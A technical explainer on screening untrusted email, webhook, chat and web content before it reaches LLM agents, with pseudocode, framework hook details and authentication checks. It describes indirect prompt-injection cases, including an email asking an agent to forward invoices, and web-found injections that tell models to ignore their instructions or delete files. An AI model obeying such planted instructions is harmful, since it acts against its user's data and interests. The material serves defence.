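# Inbound middleware chains that screen untrusted messages for LLM agents

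## What is an inbound middleware chain, and what is it for?

An inbound middleware chain is an ordered sequence of program stages that process an incoming message before it enters the context of a large language model (LLM), which is the text the model works from. Each stage receives the message with some metadata about it and returns a verdict to pass the message on unchanged, modify it, or block it. Developers place these chains in front of LLM agents because agents read email, webhook payloads, chat messages and web pages written by strangers, who can write text that redirects an agent to their own purposes. A chain reduces how much of that text reaches the model but can't be relied on to stop all of it, mainly because of how language models process text.

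### Agents, context and prompt injection

An LLM is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). An agent is an LLM run in a loop by ordinary code that gives it tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or fetching a web page. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. The context is everything the model receives in one call, usually the developer's instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps and any outside content the task requires. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

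Suppose an office manager asks her mail agent, which can read her mailbox and send mail, to summarise the morning's messages. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains two sentences about a late delivery, followed by a request that any AI assistant handling the message forward the last three invoices to an outside address before it writes the summary. The model receives the manager's request and the one in the email as text in the same context. Markers may show where the email begins and ends, but they are only more tokens, and nothing forces the model to respect them. If the model follows the request in the email, the surrounding code receives a well-formed request to send mail from a model that has permission to do so, and it sends the invoices.

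This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model himself, as when a user tries to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is inside content that somebody else asked the agent to process, like the supplier's email.

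Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Once applications began to fetch documents and feed them to the model, an attacker could plant text where an application would later retrieve it, without needing access to the application itself. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

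They also separated passive delivery, where the attacker plants text and waits for a search to pick it up, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email. This affects where the chain has to run. An email can go through the chain before the agent starts work, but a web page arrives partway through a task, as the result of a tool call. A developer who wants to screen both needs a hook (a point in the agent framework where outside code can run) for each.

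### Middleware before language models

Middleware chains were already used in web programming, where middleware is code that wraps the function that answers a request. The *Middleware* page in the documentation for Django, a widely used Python web framework, compares the arrangement to an onion. A request passes inward through the layers in the order listed in a settings file until it reaches the function at the core, and the response passes back out through the same layers in reverse. Each layer has one job. The order matters because one layer may depend on another. For example, Django's authentication layer stores the logged-in user in the session, so it has to run after the layer that sets up the session. Any layer can also answer the request itself, and then the layers inside it and the core function don't run.

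Mail filters are a closer comparison because they handle content from strangers. Sendmail's *Architecture* document describes Milter, an interface that lets outside programs check and change messages in the Sendmail mail server. The administrator decides which filters run and in what order. In the document's example, a site sends mail through a virus scanner, then through a spam-catching service, and finally adds a required footer to the messages that pass. Sendmail's *Milter API* lists the values a filter can return to report its decision, including "continue" and "reject". The mail server Postfix supports the same interface. According to Postfix's *MILTER README*, the first filter may modify or reject the content, and the second receives it only if the first did not reject it.

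If a filter hangs or crashes, Sendmail can either carry on as if the filter did not exist or behave as if a required resource were missing, which generally means returning a temporary error to the sender. Security engineers call the first failing open and the second failing closed. Anyone who builds a chain for an agent faces the same choice at every stage.

Chat bots without language models had inbound hooks too. PoshBot, a bot that runs PowerShell commands from a chat room, has six points at which an administrator can insert scripts. Scripts at the earliest point, PreReceive, get the original message and can modify, analyse or drop it before the bot handles it. An example in PoshBot's *Middleware Hooks* documentation drops every message from two named users. If an LLM replaced PoshBot's command parser, an inbound middleware chain would go at PreReceive. A later hook, PreExecute, runs just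 before a command takes effect. Its counterpart in an agent is tool-call authorisation, which checks each action the agent proposes, outside the model.

### What does not carry over

The ordering, early exit and single-purpose stages all transfer to agents, but the guarantee that input-handling code can give in older software does not. In SQL injection, somebody types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the typed text to the database engine strictly as a value, so the engine can never interpret it as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on Schneier on Security, describes a similar fix in the telephone network. Voices and control signals had shared one line, so callers could exploit the network by whistling the right tones. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s prevented this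 by moving the signals to a separate channel.

An LLM has no second channel to move the instructions to. David C's point is that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, only a next token to predict, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. Arcjet's *How to sanitize user input before passing it to an LLM* comes to the same conclusion from the programmer's side: a model has "no parser and no grammar", so there is nothing to escape against. A backslash before a quotation mark changes how a database reads a string. In a prompt it produces the same sentence with a backslash in it. (Arcjet sells a detector for incoming text, and also the check on actions that it recommends putting behind the detector.)

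David C therefore describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own, like the mail agent in the example. He thinks designers should put more effort into fixed rules that limit what the system can do than into keeping malicious content away from the model, which is a reason not to use inbound chains, or at least not to rely on them. He is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. He quotes with approval a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the office manager's agent couldn't send her invoices anywhere while it had a stranger's email in its context.

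That rule is sound, but it limits a mail agent's usefulness, because much of the agent's value comes from acting on mail that outsiders send. Most designs therefore use some of both. This is called defence in depth, which means using several protections in succession, chosen so that an attack that gets through one still has to get through the others. It works to the extent that the protections fail on different attacks, so two detectors that miss the same attacks protect little better than one.

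### Four sources and a minimal chain

Four kinds of inbound content account for most of what a chain has to handle.

- **Email** reaches an agent from anybody who knows the address. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing messages that carried a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports, the sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it past filters that judge by reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.
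- **Webhooks** are HTTP requests that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a payment or a new support ticket. The sending service may be entirely trustworthy while the text fields inside come from anyone at all. GitHub Next's *Canary* page cites a case in which an attack on a software package began with an injection in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI workflow read in order to sort it.
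- **Chat messages** come through services like WhatsApp, Signal and Google Chat. For these there are already ready-made stages: it-huset's *channel-guard*, a plug-in for the agent framework OpenClaw, has a language model score each message before the agent processes it.
- **Scraped pages** are those the agent fetches itself in the course of a task.

Arcjet adds uploaded files, file names, profile fields and transcribed audio to the list, and proposes screening any string that ends up in the context unless the developer wrote it.

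A minimal chain for the supplier's email might have five stages.

1. **Labelling.** Code attaches a provenance label, metadata which records that the message came from outside, by email, and from which address. Nothing in the message itself can change the label.
2. **Sender check.** This stage tests whether the sending server had the right to use the supplier's domain, and blocks the message if it did not.
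3. **Sanitizer.** This stage removes parts of the message that a human reader would never see and reduces the rest to canonical form, the one standard representation to which differently encoded versions of the same text all convert.
4. **Detector.** This stage estimates whether the cleaned text carries an attack, and blocks it above some threshold.
5. **Framing.** The last stage wraps the remaining text in markers that identify it to the model as outside material, and hands it over.

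If somebody forged the supplier's address, stage 2 should catch the email. If the attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, stage 2 passes it. The third sentence is visible, so stage 3 has nothing to remove. Stage 4 has a fair chance of catching it, because suppliers seldom write to AI assistants. But the attacker could leave out any mention of the assistant and ask, as a supplier might, for copies of the last three invoices to go to a new accountant. Real suppliers make such requests, so a detector strict enough to block this one would also block a good deal of honest mail. Only a check on the outgoing message could then keep the invoices from reaching the attacker.

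### Injections on the open web

For some years, attacks of this kind were mainly laboratory demonstrations. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for them in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The archive excludes sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, so it omits most social media. Google's researchers first searched for well-known injection phrases. They then used Gemini, Google's model, to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether it belonged to the surrounding page. Finally, people reviewed the results. The second and third steps were needed because most pages found by a phrase search alone are articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

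Some of the remaining injections were pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone, and some were reasonable guidance for AI summaries. Some site owners tried to make assistants recommend their business, and others tried to drive agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never stops loading. A few injections were designed to steal data, and several sites carried commands meant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found little sophistication in any of the injections and no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. It repeated the scan on several snapshots and measured a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

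It is easy to read too much into that figure. Google gives the percentage without the counts behind it, and its headings apply the word "malicious" only to data theft and destruction, while the summary in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) also includes search manipulation and the blocking of agents. A separate scan of the same archive suggests that a few prolific site owners could also change the total substantially. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases, and confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, but on only 285 hosts. One template, which tells the model to ignore its instructions and tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages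 belonging to two hosts.

Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections, often to keep AI systems off their content. The texts were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all cases across this scan and two smaller sources. A detector built on known phrases would do well against these injections, but part of the repetition must come from the method, because a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. Google acknowledges the same limit in its own scan.

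Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work by running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained them. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. This is a problem for the sanitizer in the chain above, because flattening a page to plain text is a common way to clean it and seems to discard cues that help a model tell the page's content from its instructions.

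Even a low rate of compliance matters more when the agent can do more. The security company Forcepoint, which published its findings in the same week as Google, reported a page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents that can make payments. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint considers an assistant that can only summarise low-risk, but one that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

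These counts all concern web pages, where an author plants text without knowing which agent, if any, will fetch it. Someone who writes to a mailbox or support channel has chosen the target and can try again with different wording. There is no public archive of private mail in which to count such attempts, so the figure of eight pages in a million is weak evidence of what share of the messages in an agent's inbox will be hostile.

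## How does a chain run, and what do pass, modify and block do?

The program that runs a chain is short. It sorts the stages, gives each one the message in turn, and acts on each verdict before going on to the next stage. In pseudocode:

```
function run_chain(message, stages):
    for stage in sort(stages, by priority, highest first):
        try:
            verdict = stage.check(message, time_limit = stage.time_limit)
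        on error or timeout:
            if stage.fails_closed: verdict = block(reason = "stage failed")
            else:                  verdict = pass(reason = "stage failed")
        log(message.id, stage.name, verdict.action, verdict.reason)
        message.metadata.add(verdict.labels)
        if verdict.action == "modify":
            message.content = verdict.content
        else if verdict.action != "pass":
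            return nothing
    return message
```

The message object holds the content (the text itself) and metadata such as the sender, the channel and any labels. A stage can add labels through its verdict, but it can't remove labels that earlier stages added. The code logs each verdict before acting on it, so the log includes blocks too. The final test stops the message on any verdict other than pass or modify. If it checked for the word "block" instead, a stage with a typo in its verdict would let everything through.

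Take the supplier's email with the request to forward three invoices, and assume that the attacker sent it from the supplier's real mailbox. The five-stage chain described earlier might log this:

```
msg-4127   labelling      pass     outside sender, email
msg-4127   sender check   pass     server authorised for domain
msg-4127   sanitizer      modify   removed hidden image
msg-4127   detector       block    suspected injection
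```

The labelling stage adds a provenance label without changing the text. The sender check finds nothing wrong. The sanitizer removes an invisible tracking image from the signature, and the program replaces the content with the cleaned version before the detector reads it. The detector's score is above its threshold, so the function returns nothing. The framing stage never runs, and the agent summarises the morning's mail without this message. If the score had been lower, the framing stage would have returned a modify verdict with the text inside markers, and the model would have received the marked text.

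### Whether later stages see the changes

Two chains with identical stages can produce different results. In the pseudocode, each stage receives the message as changed by earlier stages, but a framework can also give every stage the original and combine the results afterwards. OpenClaw's *Message and delivery hooks* documents one hook of each kind. Both are outbound, meaning they process the agent's replies on the way to the recipient. At `message_sending`, every handler (OpenClaw's word for a function that a plugin registers at a hook) receives the original text and OpenClaw keeps only the last rewrite, while at `reply_payload_sending` each handler receives the latest version.

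Suppose one handler replaces bank account numbers with asterisks and a lower-priority handler adds a footer. At `reply_payload_sending`, the recipient gets the masked number and the footer. At `message_sending`, the second handler adds its footer to the original message and overwrites the masked version, so the recipient gets the full account number. Both handlers work correctly when tested separately. In an inbound chain that followed the `message_sending` rule, the framing stage would restore whatever the sanitizer had removed.

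Developers can't assume that the rule is the same in every version. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* stated that content rewritten at `message_sending` continued to lower-priority handlers, which is the opposite of the current description. It isn't clear whether OpenClaw changed the program or corrected the documentation. Running two simple handlers that each append a letter would show which rule a given installation follows.

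Detectors also need the original message, because text that the sender hid from human readers is evidence of an attack, and the cleaned version no longer contains it. A chain can provide both versions by keeping an untouched copy in a read-only field next to the working text. The order of the stages raises the same problem, which a later section covers.

### Whether a block is final

In the pseudocode, a block ends the run, and no later stage can reverse it. OpenClaw follows the same rule at its gates, the hooks where a handler can stop an operation. At the hook before a tool call, `block: true` is final, and OpenClaw treats `block: false` as no decision. If `false` counted as approval, a handler that recognised a familiar sender could exempt the message from every later check, and an attacker who had taken over that sender's mailbox would get the same exemption.

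Tool restrictions from several handlers combine in a similar way. At `before_prompt_build`, a hook that runs while OpenClaw assembles the prompt, each handler can return a list of tools the agent may use in the current turn. OpenClaw's *Prompt and session hooks* specifies that the program keeps only the tools on every list. Context that handlers add accumulates in priority order, and if several handlers supply a replacement system prompt, the program uses the first one defined. The order of the handlers therefore affects the added context and the system prompt, but not the tool restrictions.

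Stopping at the first block saves time and money, since the expensive detectors often come last. But the log then has no entries from the stages that didn't run, so the developer can't tell whether a second detector would have caught the same message. During testing, it makes sense to run every stage and record what each would have done. Stages that only block can run at the same time because their checks are independent, while stages that transform the message have to run in order. In Docker Agent, a tool for building agents, Docker marks the hooks that transform a tool's input or response as sequential and the hook before an agent run as parallel.

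### When a stage fails

A detector that calls a model over a network will sometimes return an error or no answer. If the stage fails open, every message that arrives during an outage passes through unchecked, so a sender who can crash the detector can bypass it. If the stage fails closed, an outage blocks legitimate messages too, and the same sender can crash the detector to stop the agent from receiving messages.

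The developer cdot65's plugin for screening OpenClaw's messages with Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks scanning service, fails closed by default. It records a failed scan as a critical detection, and an operator has to change a setting to make it fail open. In *Design Decisions*, cdot65 argues that a security incident is worse than downtime and that failing open turns outages into opportunities for attack. A circuit breaker, which lets messages through after too many errors, would keep the agent available but give attackers the same opportunity. cdot65's *Hook Lifecycle (v2.1.0)* shows the same default in a later release.

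That argument is convincing for an agent that can make payments or run commands, but weaker for one that only summarises, where a missed message may do more harm than a distorted summary. The choice also depends on the stage. The labelling stage should fail closed, because if it fails open, everything after it treats a stranger's text as if it had no known origin. A stage that only guesses the language of a message can fail open with little risk.

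In OpenClaw, the hook determines whether a handler's failure blocks the run. According to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, handlers have 15 seconds at both the gate before an agent run and `before_prompt_build`. An error or timeout at the gate blocks the run, but at `before_prompt_build` the program logs the failure and skips the handler. If the skipped handler was meant to remove the agent's payment tool for one turn, the agent would keep the tool. OpenClaw therefore advises developers to put policy requirements at a gate that blocks on error.

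When a handler's time limit expires, OpenClaw stops waiting for the handler, but the handler's code keeps running and can still send a notice or write to a database. The limit also can't interrupt synchronous JavaScript, code that runs without pausing to wait for anything. A badly written pattern match that takes a minute will run for the full minute even if the limit is shorter.

A system can sometimes delay the message instead of letting it in or losing it. Sendmail's temporary error does this for email, because the sending server tries again later. OpenClaw's *Durable channel ingress* describes the equivalent for chat. For services that deliver by webhook, such as Slack and Google Chat, OpenClaw confirms receipt only after it has stored the message, so the service can retry if storage fails. IRC, Mattermost and Twitch can't send an accepted message again. If OpenClaw treats a failed security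 check at this point like failed storage, the same setting would delay a message on Slack but lose it on IRC.

### What each position allows

The framework, more than the stage, determines which verdicts are possible. OpenClaw has five hooks on the inbound path:

| Hook | When it runs | What a stage there can do | On error or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| `before_channel_ingress` | Before OpenClaw stores the raw message | Alter or refuse | Refuses the message; 15-second limit |
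| `inbound_claim` | When a message belongs to a conversation bound to the plugin | Take over the message | Logs the failure and tries the next handler; no limit by default |
| `message_received` | When a message arrives | Observe only | Logs the failure and continues; no limit by default |
| `before_dispatch` | Before the message goes to the model in the normal way | Take over the message, with or without a reply | Logs the failure and tries the next handler; no limit by default |
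| `before_agent_run` | After OpenClaw has built the prompt, before the model receives it | Pass or block | Blocks the run; 15-second limit |

Only `before_channel_ingress` can change the text, so it is the natural place for a sanitizer. It receives the event as the chat service sent it, so a sanitizer there has to parse each service's format. The hook is new; the September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Hook reference* does not list it.

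At the other end of the path, `before_agent_run` gives a stage the current message, the conversation history and the system prompt. A detector there can judge the message in context, but it can't remove a suspicious sentence and let the rest through, because the hook accepts only pass and block. OpenClaw rejects a verdict in any other form, which the May 2026 documentation described as failing closed. A developer who wants all five stages of the minimal chain therefore has to spread them over several hooks, each with different rules for failure.

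None of these five hooks covers a web page the agent fetches during a task. The hook that can rewrite a tool's result, `tool_result_persist`, runs synchronously just before the result goes into the transcript, so a handler there can strip hidden characters but can't wait for a model to score the page. If the handler fails, OpenClaw ignores it. A later section describes other traffic that no hook covers.

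### Two plugins and an observe-only hook

OpenClaw starts `message_received` handlers when an inbound message arrives but ignores whatever they return, so a detector placed there cannot block the message. The code that cdot65 quotes also does not wait for the handlers to finish. According to cdot65, this keeps one slow plugin from delaying delivery or halting the system, which is reasonable for logging.

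The early version of cdot65's plugin scanned the message at `message_received`, saved the result, and used it at later hooks. Before the agent started, the plugin added a warning to the context with instructions suited to the threat, such as not to follow any instructions in the user's message. If the agent then tried to use a tool on the list for that threat, the plugin refused. It blocked database and shell tools for a suspected SQL injection, and all 18 tools that could act on the outside world for a suspected attack on the agent. Finally, it checked the outgoing reply.

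In this design, OpenClaw didn't wait for the scan, so the agent could start before the result existed. The plugin looked up the saved result by a hash, a short number computed from the text, and ran a new scan if it found none. The hash kept the plugin from using the result of an earlier message in the same conversation. But it was a fast 32-bit hash, which gives no protection against a sender who deliberately writes two texts with the same value. A cryptographic hash would be safer and take very little extra compute. Saved results expired after 30 seconds, which is short for the tool check because an agent can easily work on one message for longer.

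cdot65 presents the arrangement as defence in depth, which is true of one kind of failure. If the model ignores the warning, the tool check still applies. But the warning and the tool check both depend on the same scan, and a message that the scan misses meets neither.

The plugin later gained an inbound block. cdot65's *Hooks Overview* lists 12 hooks and places the block at `before_message_write`, which runs just before OpenClaw saves a message to the transcript. Under OpenClaw's current rules this hook is synchronous too, so a stage there can't wait for a scan and must use a result it already has.

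channel-guard, the plug-in that has a language model score each message, took a simpler course. it-huset put it at `before_dispatch`, which runs after OpenClaw has routed the message and before the agent processes it. (OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 listed this hook as outbound, but the current version agrees with channel-guard's use of it.) The hook doesn't have a block verdict as such. A handler claims the message by returning `handled: true`, OpenClaw skips the remaining handlers, and the model never gets it. A plugin that answers a routine command returns the same value, so only the plugin's own log shows which messages it stopped as attacks.

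channel-guard blocks a message when its scoring model is unavailable, but that protection exists only inside the plugin. If the plugin itself crashes, the hook's rule applies, and OpenClaw logs the error and carries on. An operator could cause the same result by accident. channel-guard allows each request to its scoring model 10 seconds, and it splits messages longer than 10,000 characters into pieces that it scans one after another. If the operator sets a 15-second limit on the hook to keep the agent responsive, a long message can run past it, and under OpenClaw's current rules for this hook the message would then go through unscreened. Failing closed in the plugin is not enough when the hook around it fails open.

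### How other frameworks run their chains

LangChain, Mastra and Microsoft Agent Framework, three toolkits for building agents, differ mainly in how a stage lets a message continue. LangChain's middleware runs in the same onion order as Django's, and a hook can jump straight to the end. One LangChain hook runs once at the start of a task and another runs before every call to the model, so only the second can screen a web page fetched during the task. Mastra's input processors work like the pseudocode. Each receives the messages as the previous one left them and can abort the request.

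In Microsoft Agent Framework, each middleware stage receives the rest of the chain as a function and must call it for processing to continue. If a stage doesn't make that call, the message stops, whereas if an OpenClaw handler doesn't return a verdict, the message goes through. The first behaviour is safer for a security stage, because a developer notices a silent agent much sooner than a detector that does nothing. The Hermes agent mixes the two, according to Nous Research's *Event Hooks*. It logs hook errors and continues, but it also allows a shell script that runs before a tool call to fail closed.

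### Between pass and block

Many messages are neither clearly safe nor clearly hostile, so chains need an option between passing and blocking them. channel-guard delivers a message normally if it scores below 0.4, delivers it with a security warning between 0.4 and 0.8, and rejects it above 0.8. These thresholds are defaults, and it-huset tells operators to adjust them to the risk they can accept.

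In the pseudocode's terms, a warning is a modify verdict because it changes what the model reads. It is the weakest of the intermediate actions, since the model may follow the attack anyway. The warning may also fail to arrive, because channel-guard queues it for the model's next turn. If queueing fails, the plugin blocks the message by default. But if OpenClaw doesn't supply the conversation identifier, the plugin only logs the warning and lets the message pass.

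**A label** is useful only if later code reads it. OpenClaw can classify a turn's input as coming from an external user, another session or the system, and it passes this classification to handlers at `before_prompt_build`. A handler could then reduce the list of tools for a turn that began with an outside message. This is close to the rule David C endorsed, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The classification is sometimes missing, even for some ordinary human messages, and OpenClaw warns that its absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. It is safer for a handler to treat an unlabelled message as an outside one.

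**Quarantine** means blocking a message but keeping a copy where the agent can't reach it until somebody releases or deletes it. It suits email better than live chat, because an hour's delay is usually tolerable in email. A released message should carry a label showing that a person approved it, or the detector will stop it again.

**Sending the decision to a human** works best when the question is concrete. An office manager may not recognize a prompt injection, but she knows whether three invoices should go to an address she has never seen. OpenClaw requests approval at the tool call for this reason or a similar one. The run pauses, and the user can allow the action once, allow it always, or deny it. In the documentation's example, a request left unanswered for a minute counts as a denial. After one handler asks for approval, another can still block the call. "Allow always" is the risky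 answer because the permission still applies when a later message gets the agent to attempt the same action.

The handler can also receive the identity of the person who started the run. OpenClaw advises treating any missing detail as unproven and failing closed if the policy needs that detail.

### What a blocked message leaves behind

An agent's transcript is part of the context for its next turn, so if a chain blocks a message but the framework saves it in the conversation history, the attack still reaches the model on the next turn. When a handler at `before_agent_run` blocks a run, OpenClaw therefore stores only a replacement text, the plugin's identity and the time, and leaves the original out of the transcript. OpenClaw recommends this hook for stopping a turn without retaining the prompt, which suggests that claiming a message at an earlier hook doesn't guarantee that the prompt is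 discarded. Anyone who relies on channel-guard should check what remains in the history after it rejects a message.

The log needs similar care. A reason such as "asked assistant to forward invoices to [address]" repeats part of the attack, and developers increasingly use agents to read logs. OpenClaw keeps the internal reason for a block out of both its logs and the transcript, and suggests recording the plugin, the outcome, the time and a safe category. The reasons in the pseudocode should likewise come from a fixed list. An example entry in cdot65's *prisma airs audit* adds the sender, the channel, a severity, and the message and scan IDs, which is enough to find the message again. The full text can stay in the quarantine store if investigators need it.

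Deciding what to tell the sender is harder. A precise explanation helps an attacker revise the message and try again, while silence leaves an honest supplier believing that the message arrived. The best compromise is usually a neutral notice that the message could not go through, with another way to get in touch, although this still tells an attacker that the attempt failed. OpenClaw makes this easy by keeping the internal reason separate from the user-facing message. For email, the chain should send the notice only if the sender check succeeded. Otherwise, notices will go to people whose addresses an attacker forged. If OpenClaw crashes after sending the notice but before marking the message as finished, it processes the message again on restart and can send the notice twice. To prevent this, OpenClaw provides a helper function that records such one-time actions.

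The agent's own user also needs to know that a message was blocked. The blocked email in the example also contained two genuine sentences about a late delivery, and the office manager will miss them unless the summary mentions that the chain held back a message from that supplier. Code should write that line from the metadata, so that the model never has to read the message to report it.

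## What should be checked about the sender and channel before the text is judged?

The first stages of a chain establish where a message came from, using checks that don't depend on its wording. Otherwise, the chain might report that it held back a message from a supplier when somebody had forged the supplier's address. Rephrasing the message doesn't help an attacker here, because he needs a signing key or somebody else's account. But these checks can't establish that the text is safe, partly because the service that delivers a message often didn't write it.

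### Webhooks

A webhook endpoint is a public web address, so anyone who learns it can send it a request. Services therefore sign their requests, usually with HMAC-SHA256. This method computes a short value from the message and a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the two values match. Someone without the key can't produce a matching value for an invented or altered message.

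Many services follow an open specification called Standard Webhooks. Under it, as Zapier's *Verify signatures* explains, the sender signs the message identifier, a timestamp and the raw body, joined by full stops. The receiver has to use the body exactly as it arrived, because parsing the JSON and writing it out again can change the bytes and break the signature. (A later section gives a security reason for checking first.) A receiver might look like this:

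```python
import base64, hashlib, hmac, time

def check_webhook(headers, raw_body, secret, seen_ids, window=300):
    msg_id = headers["webhook-id"]
    sent_at = headers["webhook-timestamp"]
    key = base64.b64decode(secret.removeprefix("whsec_"))
    signed = f"{msg_id}.{sent_at}.".encode() + raw_body
    digest = hmac.new(key, signed, hashlib.sha256).digest()
    expected = b"v1," + base64.b64encode(digest)

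    signatures = headers["webhook-signature"].split()
    if not any(hmac.compare_digest(expected, s.encode()) for s in signatures):
        return "reject"
    if abs(time.time() - int(sent_at)) > window:
        return "reject"
    if msg_id in seen_ids:
        return "duplicate"
    return "accept"
```

The caller should treat any error, such as a missing header, as a rejection. `compare_digest` takes the same time wherever the first difference falls, so an attacker can't work out the right signature piece by piece from response times. According to Svix, a webhook infrastructure company, the header can hold several signatures while the sender is changing its secret, so the code loops over them.

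The last two checks deal with replay. Svix points out that if someone captures a genuine request and sends it again, the signature still verifies because the copy is exact. An agent that ships goods when it receives a payment event could then ship them twice. The timestamp check rejects copies older than five minutes, the default in the Standard Webhooks libraries according to Zapier, and the store of seen identifiers catches copies that arrive sooner.

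The store of message identifiers must also handle legitimate retries. According to the documentation of Openlayer, a monitoring service for AI systems, a retry keeps the original identifier but carries the time of the new attempt. The receiver should answer a duplicate with a success code, or the sender will keep trying. It should keep identifiers for as long as the sender might retry, and record each identifier in the same database transaction as its message. If the receiver crashes after recording the identifier but before saving the message, it will treat the retry as a duplicate and the message will be lost.

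Some services don't sign a timestamp. GitHub signs only the payload, according to a guide by Optimi, so a receiver can't use a signed time to reject an old copy. The signature doesn't cover the delivery identifier either, so an attacker could replay the payload under a new one. A receiver could catch such replays by storing a hash of each body, but it would occasionally drop a genuine event identical to an earlier one.

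A request that passes all three checks was sent recently by someone with the key and has not been received before. But if a stranger puts an injection in the title of a GitHub issue, GitHub signs that title along with the rest of the payload. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* therefore tells operators to treat webhook payloads as untrusted content, even when they come from systems the operators control.

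### Email

Email authentication depends on three standards that a domain owner sets up through domain name system (DNS) records. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, and the receiving server checks the connecting server's IP address against the list. However, SPF uses the domain in the return address that the servers exchange, which can differ from the From line that people read. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature over the body and selected headers, which the receiver verifies with a public key from the signing domain's DNS records. Any domain can sign, including one the attacker owns.

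DMARC checks SPF and DKIM results against the domain in the From line. A message passes if either check succeeds for a matching domain. The From domain's owner can also publish a policy to ask receivers to quarantine, reject or take no action on messages that fail.

A DMARC pass on the supplier's email means the message came from a server authorised for the supplier's domain or carries that domain's signature. The pass doesn't identify who wrote the message. At a public mail provider, only the provider's login controls who can use the name before the @ sign. An attacker can also pass by registering a domain one letter away from the supplier's and setting up all three standards for it, or by taking over the supplier's real mailbox.

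The mail server is the best place to reject a message that fails authentication, while the sending server is still trying to deliver it. The sending server then receives the refusal directly, no notice goes to a forged address, and the agent's code never handles the message. Some legitimate mail also fails, because forwarding can break SPF and a mailing list that adds a footer can break DKIM. It is reasonable to reject failing messages when the domain's owner requests it and label the rest as unauthenticated, so that later stages can restrict what the agent does with them.

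A stage that runs after the mail server can read the outcome of the authentication checks in the Authentication-Results header that the server adds. A sender can add the same header, so the stage should accept only the one from its own server, and the server should delete any incoming one that carries the server's name.

### Chat

Chat services authenticate accounts and attach an account identifier to each message. The sender check should use this identifier and ignore the display name, which users can often change. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every approved plugin for receiving outside messages keeps an allowlist of identifiers and silently drops messages from anyone else. For Telegram and Discord, the user adds accounts to the list by pairing. She messages the bot, it replies with a code, and she approves the code in her own session. A stranger can also get a code, but he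 would have to persuade her to approve it.

For group chats, Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's identity rather than the room's, because a rule that admits the room admits everyone in it. Admitting the whole room is a more serious mistake if the channel also carries approvals. Claude Code can forward a permission request to the user's phone and accept a "yes" with a five-letter code as the answer, so anyone who can reply through the channel can approve tool use. Anthropic therefore limits this feature to channels that authenticate the sender.

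Some agents are designed to accept requests from anyone in a group. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Slack in June 2026, lets anyone in a channel give it tasks. It responds within the scope of an attached bundle of access rights, according to the security company Tenable. Inviting a contractor to such a channel therefore also lets the contractor use the agent.

OpenClaw recommends mention gating for groups, where the agent responds only to messages that address it by name. This reduces the number of messages it acts on, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can also type the agent's name.

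### Fetched pages

A web page has no sender, so the closest substitute is its address. An encrypted connection shows that the server controls the domain name and that nobody changed the page in transit. The fetching code should follow redirects one at a time and apply the same rules to each new address, because an approved site can redirect to an unapproved one or to a private address inside the operator's network. The label should record the final address, which returned the content.

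Even the right address is weak evidence of who wrote the text. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) studied 17 plugins that add AI chatbots to websites. Fifteen had scrapers that collected strangers' text, such as customer reviews, along with the site's own. In a random sample of 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 36 displayed reviews or comments, and 13 of those 36 shops' chatbots gave specific details from them when asked. The shop owners had only told the plugin to read their own websites. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

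A scraper can avoid this by labelling parts of a page separately, with product descriptions as the site's own text and reviews as outside text. This requires the page's structure, which the plugins mostly stripped out. If the code can't tell who wrote a passage, it should give the whole page the lower level of trust.

### Provenance labels

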